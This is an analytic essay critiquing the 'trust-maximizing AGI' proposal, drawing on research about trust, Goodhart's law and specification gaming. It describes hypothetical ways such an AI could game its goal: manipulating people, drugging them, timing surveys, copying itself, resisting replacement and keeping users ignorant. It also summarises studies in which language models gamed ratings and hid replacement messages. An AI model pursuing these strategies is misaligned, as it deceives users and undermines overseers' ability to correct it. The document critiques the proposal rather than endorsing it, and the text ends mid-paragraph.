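# How an AI built to maximise human trust fails when "trust" and "human" are poorly defined

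## The proposal and its undefined words

A trust-maximiser is a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose final goal is to make the total trust that humans have in it as large as possible. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. It comes from "Trust-maximizing AGI", an essay by Jan Kirchner, then a doctoral student in computational neuroscience in Frankfurt, and Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who publishes science fiction as Karl Olsberg and blogs about AI risk. They developed it at AI Safety Camp, a non-profit that brings together researchers from varied backgrounds to work on open problems in AI safety. They posted it on 25 February 2022, according to the *AI Safety Camp* index on LessWrong, a web forum with a long history of discussing AI risk. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly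 any intellectual task a person can, though much of the essay concerns one that can do far more.

Kirchner and von Wendt considered giving such a system the goal "maximize the total expected trust in it by human adults". They asked whether this would be a good idea, assuming that somebody could define "total expected trust" in a reasonable and implementable way. They did not define it themselves, and most of the trouble with the proposal comes from that assumption.

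### Why trust

Kirchner and von Wendt started with the problem of deception. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they assumed that almost any final goal gives a capable AI a reason to gather power, because power would help achieve it. People will usually want to limit that power, but they are fairly easy to fool and are the weakest part of most security systems, so lying to them will often be the easiest way around the limits. Training may also lead to deception, if a system learns to behave as its trainers wish only while they can still change it.

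A fraudster or a politician needs other people's trust for a while, as a means to something else. The two instead considered an AI that ultimately wanted trust itself. They argued that, under certain conditions, such an AI might never reach a point where it could do without that trust, and honesty might then become its best long-run policy.

Von Wendt gave another reason in the discussion below the essay. People tend to trust someone who benefits them and respects their values. Trust might therefore work as a signal for all those values at once, so nobody would have to write them down. An honest trust-maximiser would learn what people care about and respect it, because doing so would raise their trust. This shortcut is attractive because any list of human values will probably leave out something important, but people still react when someone violates an unlisted value.

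Kirchner and von Wendt expected useful sub-goals to follow. An honest trust-maximiser could raise the general level of trust by reducing conflict and supporting education. It would also have reason to strengthen democratic institutions and law enforcement, and to fight disinformation, corruption and crime. Human survival would be another sub-goal, because trust depends on people. To get more computing power, the system might try to persuade people with truthful arguments. Von Wendt later added that it would have to find ways to benefit groups with opposed interests and ease the fears that set them against one another. Other sub-goals were less comfortable, since the system would still protect itself and seek power, and might try to prevent the development of rival AIs that were willing to deceive. Kirchner and von Wendt thought this could end with a "benevolent dictator" whom most people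 wouldn't mind.

All of these are the sub-goals of an *honest* trust-maximiser. One that had settled on deception would have reason to want some of the opposite things, such as a less educated public and weaker investigators, because educated people and good investigators uncover lies. Kirchner and von Wendt also saw this, writing that the system could improve the odds of whichever strategy it chose. The sub-goals are therefore no independent evidence that the goal is good, because the system adopts them only after it has chosen honesty.

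### What the two authors left out

Kirchner and von Wendt did not claim that the system would be safe. They explicitly left open how to define and measure trust, and how heavily the goal should weigh future trust against present trust. They also conceded that a very powerful system might become so good at lying that people could never catch it, and that they could not rule out a late switch from honesty to deception.

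One reader objected that the interesting part of alignment was defining trust in a way that resists gaming, and that the essay had assumed this away. Von Wendt agreed, replying that they had left out the "hard part" because it was really hard and they had no solution. Elsewhere in the discussion he named three things that a beneficial trust-maximiser would still need: a definition that rules out "fake trust", such as the trust of people whom the AI has drugged; a reward that combines the different kinds of trust sensibly; and a safeguard that stops the system from deceiving people for a marginal gain in the score.

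They were optimistic that trust could be defined because economists already work with the concept and companies measure it when they build brands. This seems like weak support. A brand manager needs a measure good enough to compare this year's customers with last year's, and nobody in that setting is searching all possible actions for the one that raises the measure most.

Von Wendt also made a stronger claim for trust as a goal. He granted that any reward can in principle be gamed, but argued that gaming this one would undermine "justified" long-term trust, so the goal discourages its own abuse. However, the word "justified" does not appear in the goal sentence. An AI that maximises trust as that sentence describes it gains exactly as much from someone who trusts it mistakenly as from someone who is well informed, for as long as the mistake lasts. The argument works only if the definition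 of "trust" includes justification, and the essay does not define it that way.

### Objectives, proxies and Goodhart's law

The general form of this problem is older than the essay. An AI's *objective* is the quantity that its builders design or train it to maximise. Often the builders care about something they cannot measure, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in. Schools, for example, use exam marks as a proxy for learning.

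*Specification gaming* happens when a system scores well on the objective as written while defeating its purpose. Researchers often call it *reward hacking* when the score is a training reward. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give the example of a student who copies homework and gets the marks without learning anything. They also describe a robot that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, which is high when the block sits on another but also when it lies upside down on the table, so the robot flipped the block over. To close that loophole, the designers would have had to add that the top face must be above the bottom face and that the two blocks must line up. It is easy to forget such a condition, even for a task that a small child understands.

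Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They add that a better algorithm can make things worse, because it may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts the matter in symbols. Let $r^*(x,y)$ be the true value, to the developers, of output $y$ in situation $x$, and let $\tilde r(x,y)$ be the proxy that they actually reward. The proxy is misspecified if it fails to preserve the true ordering, for instance if there are two outputs $y$ and $y'$ with

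$$\tilde r(x,y) > \tilde r(x,y') \quad\text{but}\quad r^*(x,y) < r^*(x,y').$$

A proxy can contain many such pairs and still be useful, because early in training the outputs that score well are mostly better. The harm comes when optimisation pushes the system towards unfamiliar outputs, whose scores depend mostly on superficial signs of quality. The system then learns to produce those signs without improving the outputs themselves.

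This is an instance of *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone puts pressure on them for purposes of control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a shop's survey might measure customer satisfaction tolerably well until the manager ties bonuses to the results and staff start begging customers for top marks.

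David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four variants of Goodhart's law, which *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Trust is vulnerable to all four. In the regressional case, the most trusted of a hundred advisers is probably good but also somewhat lucky or charming. In the extremal case, more trust may go with more reliability among ordinary advisers, but that is little evidence about an adviser whom everyone trusts completely. Such complete trust may be easier to achieve by indoctrination than by merit. In the causal case, competent people often sound confident, but training an adviser to sound confident adds no competence. In the adversarial case, someone who knows how others decide whom to trust can try to exploit it, as confidence tricksters do.

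*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* summarises the wider literature as agreeing that the gap between proxy and true quality widens as optimisation pressure grows, and that the gap is a property of the proxy, not of the optimiser's intent. A deceptive trust-maximiser therefore need not be hostile to anyone; it only has to be good at raising a number that differs from what its designers meant.

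The designers could only partly avoid these problems by letting people judge the results instead of writing rules. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was meant to learn from human evaluators how to grasp an object. It learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. They also point out that an AI can influence an objective that exists in people's minds. A traffic system can earn a high score by giving its users good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach. A trust-maximiser would have an unusually direct incentive to influence people in this way, because trust is itself a state of mind in the people it constantly deals with.

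Language models already do something similar on a small scale. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tests models in eight settings. In one, a model plays a customer-service agent that has been told to share a rating link at the end of each conversation. Some of the simulated customers are friendly and satisfied, and others are belligerent. A model gaming its rating would omit the link more often with the belligerent customers, so the paper measures gaming as the difference between the two omission rates. In another setting, an email assistant can hide a message recommending that the user replace it with a better assistant.

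Every frontier model that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Average rates were highest in settings other than the rating link, such as a sales quota and an easy coding task with a faulty test, so the rating link is a clear illustration but not the strongest evidence. The tested models also date mostly from 2025. Still, two of the findings bear directly on the trust proposal. In four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning (training by reward on problems that call for extended thought) raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%. And when the researchers explicitly told models not to exploit a particular feature of the environment, gaming fell substantially but did not disappear. Adding an exclusion to the wording therefore helps, but a model may still exploit a loophole even when the designers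 know exactly which one to exclude.

### The goal sentence in parts

Kirchner and von Wendt gave no formula, but their description of the goal, a discounted sum of trust over time, fits something like

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\sum_{i\in H_t}T_i(t)\right].$$

Here $H_t$ is the set of human adults at time $t$, and $T_i(t)$ is the trust that person $i$ has in the AI at that time. The factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later trust less weight, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probability. Despite the precise-looking notation, each symbol involves a decision that somebody still has to make.

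The largest gap is the missing definition of trust, $T_i$. Trust might be a belief about how the AI will behave, a feeling of being cared for, or a willingness to depend on it, and a person can have one of these without the others. Von Wendt said he meant the "fuzzy human concept", with a rational and an emotional side, like a child's trust in her mother. This gives a human reader a rough idea of what he meant, but it doesn't specify what a machine should count.

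The words "in it" don't specify what people are supposed to trust. An AGI might be a loose network of systems, or might make copies of itself, and people could trust one part and fear another. Kirchner and von Wendt suggested attaching the trust to a brand, as customers do with "Google", which would give the AI a strong reason to control where its brand appears. But they recognised that a brand can go on anything, so the AI could buy products that people already trust and put its own label on them, raising its score without changing its conduct. They left it to a future definition to prevent this hack.

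The phrase "by human adults" determines $H_t$, who is in the group. Kirchner and von Wendt wanted to count only clear-minded adults who can make rational, informed decisions, free of drugs and psychological pressure. This restriction is sensible, but it replaces one undefined word with several. It leaves open how much persuasion amounts to pressure and who certifies that a mind is clear.

"Total" covers two sums, one over people and one over time. The essay stresses the sum over time, and von Wendt explained that he meant the area under a curve of trust plotted against time. But he also expected the AI to want as many humans as possible, so the number of people counts too. Time does not appear in the sentence itself, and $\gamma$ has no value until someone picks one. "Expected" is easier to overlook. It depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so if the AI puts the chance that a lie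 will be exposed at one in a thousand, it will plan on that figure whether or not it is correct.

The choice to maximize trust is itself unusual. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the design objective for trust as appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. It adds that AI agents complicate this objective because they can produce confidence and warmth without demonstrated competence. On this view, a person is right to trust an unreliable system less, but the formula above treats that lower trust as a shortfall.

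The AI's behaviour depends heavily on how it interprets "trust" and "human". Suppose it takes "trust" to mean answering yes to the survey question "Do you trust this system?" It can then pay people to say yes, or threaten those who say no, much as an autocratic regime produces its election results. If every adult on Earth says yes, the total is as high as it can go, even if people are privately terrified of the AI.

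Suppose the designers have defined "trust" exactly right, but the AI's concept of a "human adult" includes simulated people running on its own computers. It can create billions of them who sincerely trust it and have no grounds for complaint, without lying to them or forcing them. Each one adds to the sum of trust, until the people Kirchner and von Wendt had in mind account for a negligible share of it.

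## What "trust" can mean

Philosophers often treat trust as a relation with three places. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, follows much of the literature in writing it as "A trusts B to ϕ", where ϕ is an action. A patient can trust her doctor to set a broken arm without trusting him to invest her savings. The goal Kirchner and von Wendt proposed mentions the people who trust and the thing they trust, but not what they trust it to do.

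Trust in one task may reveal little about trust in another. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) quotes the psychologist Robert Hoffman on his word processor. He is sure that it will handle simple documents and also sure that it will crash on long ones. To combine such attitudes into a total, somebody would have to list the tasks and weight them. If every task had the same weight, an AI could accumulate trust in millions of trivial ones, such as telling the time in every village on Earth, while people refused to let it run a power station.

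Von Wendt drew a similar distinction when a reader objected that people often stick with a leader who lies to them. He replied that even loyal followers may not believe what such a leader tells them, but they do trust him to serve their interests. He thought an honest trust-maximiser would have to win both kinds of trust. But the goal sentence doesn't require both, so an AI could do quite well as a known liar that everybody thinks is on their side.

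### Willingness, attitude and feeling

Most psychological research on trust in AI draws on a model that the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes trust in this model as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because one expects that party to do a particular thing. The expectation depends on how one perceives the party's ability, benevolence and integrity. These perceptions of trustworthiness lead to an attitude of trust, which may then lead to trusting behaviour.

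The weak point is that all three qualities are *perceived*. An AI could secretly cause a power cut, restore power within the hour, refuse any reward and publish a frank account of the repair. People would see ability, benevolence and integrity, and would become more willing to depend on it.

In 2004, the engineering psychologists John Lee and Katrina See proposed an influential definition of trust in automation: the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. An AI could produce this kind of trust by changing people's goals instead of helping them better. Someone who has learned to want only what the AI can easily provide will correctly expect it to help them.

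Both definitions mention vulnerability, which creates a problem if an AI maximises trust. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that the more evidence people have about someone, the less they need to trust. Jacovi and colleagues go further and hold that trust exists only if the person perceives a risk. Suppose an AI could prove to everyone that it was unable to harm them. People would be better off, but they would no longer feel vulnerable, so their trust in this sense would disappear. A trust-maximiser would therefore have a reason to withhold the proof.

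Kirchner and von Wendt also mention a distinction that goes back to the management researcher Daniel McAllister. *Cognitive* trust rests on evidence about what the other party can do, and *affective* trust rests on an emotional response to them. Von Wendt wanted both to count. But an AI could win cognitive trust by publishing only its record on easy cases, and affective trust by acting as a devoted companion to lonely people and gently discouraging them from making other friends. Manzini and colleagues also cite evidence that human-like behaviour can compensate for low reliability, so people may trust an AI that is warm but incompetent.

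Everett and colleagues prefer to separate *performance trust* from *moral trust*, which concerns whether a system seems ethical and sincere. A system can inspire one without the other. People strongly distrust autonomous weapons, for instance, largely because they regard them as less moral, even where such weapons might be more efficient than soldiers. Moral trust requires only that people judge the AI as if it had morals, so a sincere manner may be enough.

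One could ignore people's attitudes and define trust as reliance, meaning that people use the system or follow its advice. Everett and colleagues describe a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either. Reliance can therefore be high even when the attitude of trust is lacking. An AI that drove every other adviser out of business would greatly increase reliance on itself, even if nobody thought better of it.

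### Whether anyone can trust a machine

The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting someone means relying on them and also expecting good will from them. This explains why people feel betrayed when a friend lets them down but not when a stool collapses. A famous example, which Viehoff traces to her, is Immanuel Kant's daily walk, which was so punctual that his neighbours in Königsberg could supposedly set their clocks by it. They relied on Kant but did not thereby trust him, because he wasn't walking for their benefit and would have wronged nobody by skipping it.

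If she is right, it is doubtful whether anyone can trust a machine. Ryan (2020) argues in *In AI We Trust* that nobody can. He says that when A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, believes B is competent, and is vulnerable to B's actions. A could also feel betrayed if B failed, and A attributes a suitable motive to B. This motive is good will towards A on *affective* accounts of trust, and a commitment that B ought to honour on *normative* accounts. Ryan accepts that AI can meet the conditions of confidence, competence and vulnerability. But in his view AI has no feelings and cannot bear responsibility, so it can disappoint people but never betray them.

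Another account, the *rational* one, defines trust as just a prediction that someone will do what they are relied on to do, whatever their motive. AI easily meets this definition, but Ryan replies that it describes reliance, not trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter about a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and rely on it, but it would be strange to say that they trust him.

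This example raises a problem for the trust proposal. A trust-maximiser would treat people well and respond to their reliance on it, but only because doing so raises their trust, and that motive is not good will either. Von Wendt came close to admitting this when he wrote that if people could somehow make the AI "love" them as a mother loves her children, trust in it might really be justified.

Ryan regards all trust in AI as misplaced. If he is right, an AI built to maximise trust would spread a mistake, and one obvious way to do so would be to convince people that it has feelings. But Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which does specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. His argument wouldn't apply to a future system that really had feelings and could bear responsibility.

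Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, concede that ascribing motives and commitments to AI may be an error, but they still think the concept of trust can apply. People may trust a system in a derived sense, by trusting those who built or checked it. Many people also know that they are not dealing with a moral agent and experience the relationship as one of trust anyway. Finally, "mere reliance" isn't a perfect description either, because reliance in the strict sense assumes law-like regularity, and AI systems are often too complex and opaque for that.

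Other philosophers, several of whom Viehoff discusses, drop the requirement that the trusted party be an agent. Philip Nickel holds that trusting something means giving it discretion over a matter of value and expecting it to serve its proper function. Andrea Ferrario and colleagues hold that it can be enough to rely on something without planning to gather more information about its abilities. C. Thi Nguyen describes trust as an "unquestioning attitude", which people can take towards a rope or the ground underfoot. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours did trust him once they stopped checking. Viehoff adds a practical worry about the narrower, agent-centred definitions: if machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, people can't distrust them either, so critics lose the use of the word "distrust".

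These wider accounts allow for trust in machines, but they are easy to exploit. An AI could make inspections so slow and tedious that people gave up on them, which would produce trust in Ferrario's sense. It could exhaust people with warnings until they stopped asking questions, as Nguyen's account requires, and they may then look much like people who have no need to ask. Or it could talk people into handing over decisions they would do better to keep, and then make those decisions as expected, which would fit Nickel's account.

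### Trust as belief in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues avoid some of this dispute by defining trust in AI separately from trust between people. They begin with a *contract*, meaning any explicit or implicit understanding of what the system will do, such as give correct answers, protect private data or avoid racial discrimination. The contract specifies what the AI is trusted to do, which the goal sentence leaves out. They insist that anyone discussing trust in an AI should state the contract.

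They call an AI model *trustworthy* to a contract if it can maintain that contract. A person *trusts* the model to the contract if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept vulnerability to its actions. Because trust is an attitude of the person and trustworthiness is a property of the model, either can exist without the other. The person's trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

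Jacovi and colleagues' main example is an AI model with a polished interface. A generous budget can pay for both a good interface and an accurate model, so the two often occur together, but the interface doesn't make the model accurate. Suppose a user trusts the predictions because the screen looks professional. If an engineer secretly made the predictions worse, the screen would look the same and the user would go on trusting them. The trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent and never fails the user. Jacovi and colleagues also mention a real case in which an interface could increase doctors' confidence in a tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate.

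The example suggests an experiment. Researchers measure how much people trust the model, then change its real trustworthiness, and measure trust again. They might handicap the model, improve it, or replace it with an oracle that is always right. Let $T(w)$ be people's trust when the researchers set the model's real capability to $w$, and leave everything else alone. The test looks at the difference

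$$W = T(w_{\text{high}}) - T(w_{\text{low}}).$$

Jacovi and colleagues use the amount of change to indicate how much of the trust is warranted. If the trust comes entirely from the interface, $W$ is zero. This is called an *interventionist* test because it finds a cause by intervening on it instead of looking for correlations.

Warranted trust is much closer to what a designer would want than "trust" on its own, and a designer could try to reward only that. But bad behaviour can also produce warranted trust. In a protection racket, a shopkeeper pays and trusts the racketeer not to smash the windows that month. The racketeer is able to keep this bargain, and the shopkeeper's trust depends on that ability, so the trust is warranted with respect to the contract even though the shopkeeper is being extorted. The designer therefore also has to specify which contracts are worth having.

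Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness as a capability. They note that trust between people also depends on intent, but leave intent out because they assume that an AI has none of its own. That simplification was reasonable for a program that scores loan applications, but it is less reasonable for a trust-maximiser, which might be capable of telling the truth and still have a strategic reason not to.

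Von Wendt's "justified" trust could mean at least two things. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust that is reasonable given a person's evidence from trust in something that really is trustworthy. They mostly use the first sense, since people have only their evidence to go on. This makes sense as advice to users, but as an objective for a very capable AI it would permit forgery, because people deceived by good enough forged evidence would still be justified in trusting the AI.

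### Drugs, hypnosis and other wrong causes

Von Wendt suggested defining trust to rule out "force, amnesia, drugs, hypnosis, and other means of influence", and admitted that this would not be easy. The essay counts drugging or pressuring people as deception, which is forbidden under an honest strategy. This stretches the word "deception" rather far, because an AI could announce that it was about to put a trust-raising drug in the water supply and then do so without lying.

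The items on the list also go wrong in different ways. Force mostly produces obedience, so it matters much more if trust means reliance than if it means a sincere attitude. Hypnosis might produce the attitude without any evidence. Amnesia is a harder case. Suppose an AI earns someone's trust honestly over ten years, betrays them once, and erases their memory of the betrayal. The remaining trust came from good conduct, so a rule based only on where trust came from would allow it. The rule would also have to cover evidence the person has lost.

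In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues (2005) gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray containing either oxytocin, a hormone involved in social attachment, or a placebo. The students then played a game for real money. An "investor" received 12 units and could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them to an anonymous "trustee". The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee could return any amount or nothing.

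Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 (45%) showed the maximum level of trust, compared with 6 of the 29 (21%) given a placebo. The average transfer was 17% higher in the oxytocin group. When a random mechanism replaced the trustee, oxytocin made no difference, so the drug didn't seem to make people more willing to take risks in general. Investors on oxytocin handed over more money to trustees even though the drug didn't significantly change how much they expected to get back.

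Whether the spray increased trust therefore depends on the definition. It did if trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, or the behaviour that follows from it, but apparently not if trust is a belief that the other person will keep the bargain. Kosfeld and colleagues warned that others could use the finding to induce trust and then exploit it.

However, the effect did not generally replicate. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a critical look at the field, a 2015 review had counted six failed replications. *Oxytocin and Trust* (Declerck, Boone and colleagues, 2020) then described a much larger, preregistered experiment with 677 men in Germany and Belgium. The team, which included Ernst Fehr, the original paper's senior author, expected oxytocin to increase trust most when the players had briefly met beforehand, as they had in Zurich, but found no such effect. There was a hint of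 an effect among men with little disposition to trust when the players never met, but nobody had predicted it.

The same group has since tested that hint. *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025) reports a positive result. The figures here come from AlphaGalileo's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*, a press notice about the version published in August 2026. Among 359 men who scored low in trust on a questionnaire, those given oxytocin entrusted about 15% more money than those given a placebo. With an earlier sample included, the increase was 16.9% among 578 men. Nobody has shown whether this applies to women, and the mechanism is unknown.

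Oxytocin seems to modestly increase trust in some suspicious men playing an anonymous game, so it is not a general trust drug. But a trust-maximiser would have the most to gain from suspicious people, since the others already trust it, and it could look for better drugs than the one economists tried.

The interventionist test would detect a crude drug that made people trust the AI completely whatever it did, because degrading the AI would not change their trust and $W$ would be zero. A subtler drug could defeat the test by making people overreact to good performance. Suppose that, on a scale of 0 to 100, a sober person's trust is 60 when the AI works well and 40 when it works badly, and that the drug raises the 60 to 95 but leaves the 40 unchanged. Then $W$ rises from 20 to 55. Read literally, the test would indicate that the drug had more than doubled warranted trust.

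### Persuasion and manipulation

Drugs are easy to recognise, but it is harder to say which conversations an AI may have with people whose trust it wants. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a common distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion. *Manipulation* means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. *Rational persuasion* means using honest, rational arguments so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. They add that researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins.

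One reason is that awareness comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. The writers' own beliefs moved by 13 percentage points, and fewer than 30% of them noticed the bias. This looks like manipulation, though each suggestion might have been a reasonable sentence that the writer was free to reject. In another experiment, 2,190 people talked to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed in. After three exchanges their belief had fallen by 16.5 percentage points on average, and the effect remained two months later. Bengio and colleagues call this "arguably beneficial", and most people would probably agree. But the experimenters had instructed the chatbot to lower the participants' belief, and a participant who didn't know this may not have been fully aware of how it was influencing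 her.

Endorsement doesn't settle the question either, because people who have changed their minds usually endorse their new opinion, however they came by it. Honesty in the narrow sense doesn't settle it, since a speaker who says only true things can still steer listeners a great deal by choosing which truths to mention and when.

Everett and colleagues observe that when people revise a judgement on a machine's advice, some researchers count this as trusting behaviour and others discuss it as persuasion. Von Wendt hoped that a superintelligence with deep knowledge of the human psyche could win over reluctant people without force, deception or drugs. Perhaps it could, by knowing which true sentence, in which tone of voice, would persuade each person. Some ethicists would call that excellent teaching and others would call it manipulation, so an AI can't apply a ban on manipulation until its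 designers decide whether the ban covers this kind of persuasion.

A strict ban on manipulation could stop an AI from choosing its words to suit a frightened listener, which would make it a poor doctor or teacher. Bengio and colleagues warn that efforts to minimise manipulation could make systems less useful in education. They also note that training models to produce true outputs can backfire by rewarding deception that is harder to detect. A loose ban would permit almost any method of influence short of drugs. Wherever designers set the limit, a trust-maximiser has an incentive to manipulate people as much as the limit allows.

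### What "it" refers to

Even a perfect definition of trust would leave open what people are supposed to trust. Unlike a human adviser, who is one person with one reputation, an AI can run as a thousand copies at once and change with every update. If trust in each copy counts separately, the AI can double its score by copying itself and introducing the copy to the same people. If only trust in the original counts, the copies can lie and steal without lowering the score, as long as nobody connects them with the original. The original would also have a reason to resist being replaced by a safer successor, because trust in the successor would add nothing to the score.

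Kirchner and von Wendt suggested attaching the trust to a brand, which would ease these problems because a name can stay the same when the system behind it changes. The AI could put its label on its interfaces and on books it had written, and might license the label to other AIs that met its standards of honesty. This is attractive because the AI would have to answer for everything sold under its name.

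The paper notes that the AI could cheat by rebranding products that people already trusted. The AI could also do its unpopular work through companies that don't carry the brand, and keep the brand for kindly medical advice.

Trust in a brand also combines trust in a machine with trust in the people behind it. Manzini and colleagues argue that users of AI assistants have two things to trust, the assistant and its developer, whose interests may differ from the users'. Ryan would say that users of eBay trust the company and only rely on its algorithms. Jacovi and colleagues regard trust in a model that comes from trust in its developer as trust between people, by proxy, and their definition of warranted trust doesn't apply to it. If the goal counted everybody's trust in the name "Google", the AI would get credit for any goodwill the company had earned before the AI existed. If engineers secretly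 made the AI much worse, much of that trust would remain, as with the polished interface.

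## How trust is measured, and why a combined score can still be gamed

Trust can't be observed directly, so a trust-maximiser would need something observable to measure. Researchers use *trust indicators*, which are individual measured signs of trust, such as a survey answer. To reduce the risk of an AI cheating on a survey, Kirchner and von Wendt proposed in *Trust-maximizing AGI* to reward several indicators together, including how often people interact with the system and whether they follow its recommendations.

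### Questionnaires, behaviour and games

The Trust in Automation Scale is a common questionnaire on which people rate twelve statements about a system, such as that it is reliable. McGrath and colleagues validated the scale and a shorter version in 2025. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) points out that the scores predict whether people intend to rely on a system, but do not measure how competently they use it. Someone who is being deceived by a fraudster can honestly give the fraudster the highest ratings.

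The easiest way to raise the score may be to choose when to survey people. An AI that controlled the timing could send the survey just after it answered an easy question well, and never after a mistake. People would still answer sincerely, and the AI wouldn't need to bribe them.

A designer might try to count only people who understand AI, but asking people whether they understand it doesn't help much. Verí pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own AI literacy with their test results, and found a correlation of 0.055, with a confidence interval that included zero. The evidence is thin because all three studies came from one research programme and the largest contained inconsistent figures. A proper test would be better. But in another study that Verí reviews, of 800 adults in Israel, people who knew more about AI's place in society and about how to assess knowledge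 claims tended to trust generative AI less. If the knowledge causes the lower trust, which a correlation can't establish, an AI built to maximise trust would have a reason to keep people ignorant.

Instead of asking people whether they trust an AI, researchers can record *observed reliance*, such as the share of its advice that people follow. People are less likely to inflate this measure out of politeness, but an AI can raise it by recommending what they were going to do anyway. For example, nearly all hungry people will follow advice to have lunch, whether or not they trust the AI that gave it.

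To rule this out, an experimenter can ask people to decide alone, then show them the advice and let them change their minds. This shows whether the advice influenced them, but people can also change a right answer to a wrong one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore distinguishes reliance from *appropriate* reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice.

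Suppose an AI advises Anna and Ben on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right about 90 of them. Anna follows all the advice and gets 90 answers right. Ben follows 85 of the 90 correct recommendations and only 2 of the 10 incorrect ones, so he gets 93 right. If reliance is the share of advice a person follows, Anna's is 100% and Ben's is 87%. An AI that maximised reliance would try to get Ben to follow all its advice, which would reduce his correct answers from 93 to 90.

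The trust game, which the Zurich oxytocin experiment used, puts money at stake. In the version that Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, played with a chatbot, a participant starts with 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and sends $x$ of them to the AI, which receives $3x$ and returns $y$. The payoffs are

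$$\text{participant: } 100-x+y, \qquad \text{AI: } 3x-y.$$

If the participant sends everything and the AI returns half of the 300 points, each ends up with 150. If the AI keeps everything, the participant ends up with nothing. The amount sent, $x$, is the measure of trust.

The experimenters record $x$ before the AI decides what to return, so in a single round an AI could get the maximum score by making a convincing promise and then keep all the points. If it played the same people again, it could win their trust by returning 101 of every 300 points, which makes sending everything slightly better than sending nothing. People would be right to expect their 101 points, but that would give them no reason to trust the AI's medical advice.

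### When the indicators disagree

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI advice. They concluded that trust scores don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, and that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Interventions meant to help people rely on AI appropriately had a positive effect in seven of the studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

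People can rely on an AI that they say they distrust. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students in computer science while they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering. The students considered AI error-prone but used it a lot, and they trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them for help. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but liked that "I can check it privately without anyone judging me". Eight interviews can't establish how common this is, and the students described their own habits, which weren't logged. Still, stated trust and reliance plausibly differed because the students based their trust on competence, and their reliance on convenience and the fear of embarrassment.

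An AI that gets credit for being used could exploit this fear by occasionally remarking, probably truthfully, that teaching assistants are very busy. Pal and colleagues want educational AI to help students approach a human instead, for example by drafting questions for office hours. An AI that did this successfully could lose points under the essay's proposal.

In one experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured stated trust, engagement and behaviour in the trust game. They randomly assigned 2,400 people in six countries to different versions of a chatbot, and everybody knew they were talking to an AI. The most humanlike version had a name and a human emoji, varied its response speed and wrote warmly. The least humanlike one had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

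People sent the two versions almost the same amount in the trust game (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and further tests ruled out all but a small effect. But people sent more messages to the humanlike version, by about 0.25 standard deviations. So frequency of interaction, one of the indicators that Kirchner and von Wendt suggested, rose while trust in the game did not.

The effect of humanlike design on stated trust also varied by country. It increased stated trust in Brazil, but in Japan stated trust fell when the researchers changed the chatbot's presentation without making its conversation warmer. These results are exploratory. Only about 100 people in each country used each version, and they had short chats with a 2024 model about everyday topics such as food. If the pattern is real, an AI could raise its survey scores by being chatty in Brazil and plain in Japan, without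 becoming more reliable in either country.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) give designers a reason to doubt the indicators even when they agree. In *Critical or Compliant?*, they showed 800 people an AI's moral judgement about a situation, along with its reasoning. In some cases they had damaged the reasoning by leaving out a step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether they saw an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system to make similar ones.

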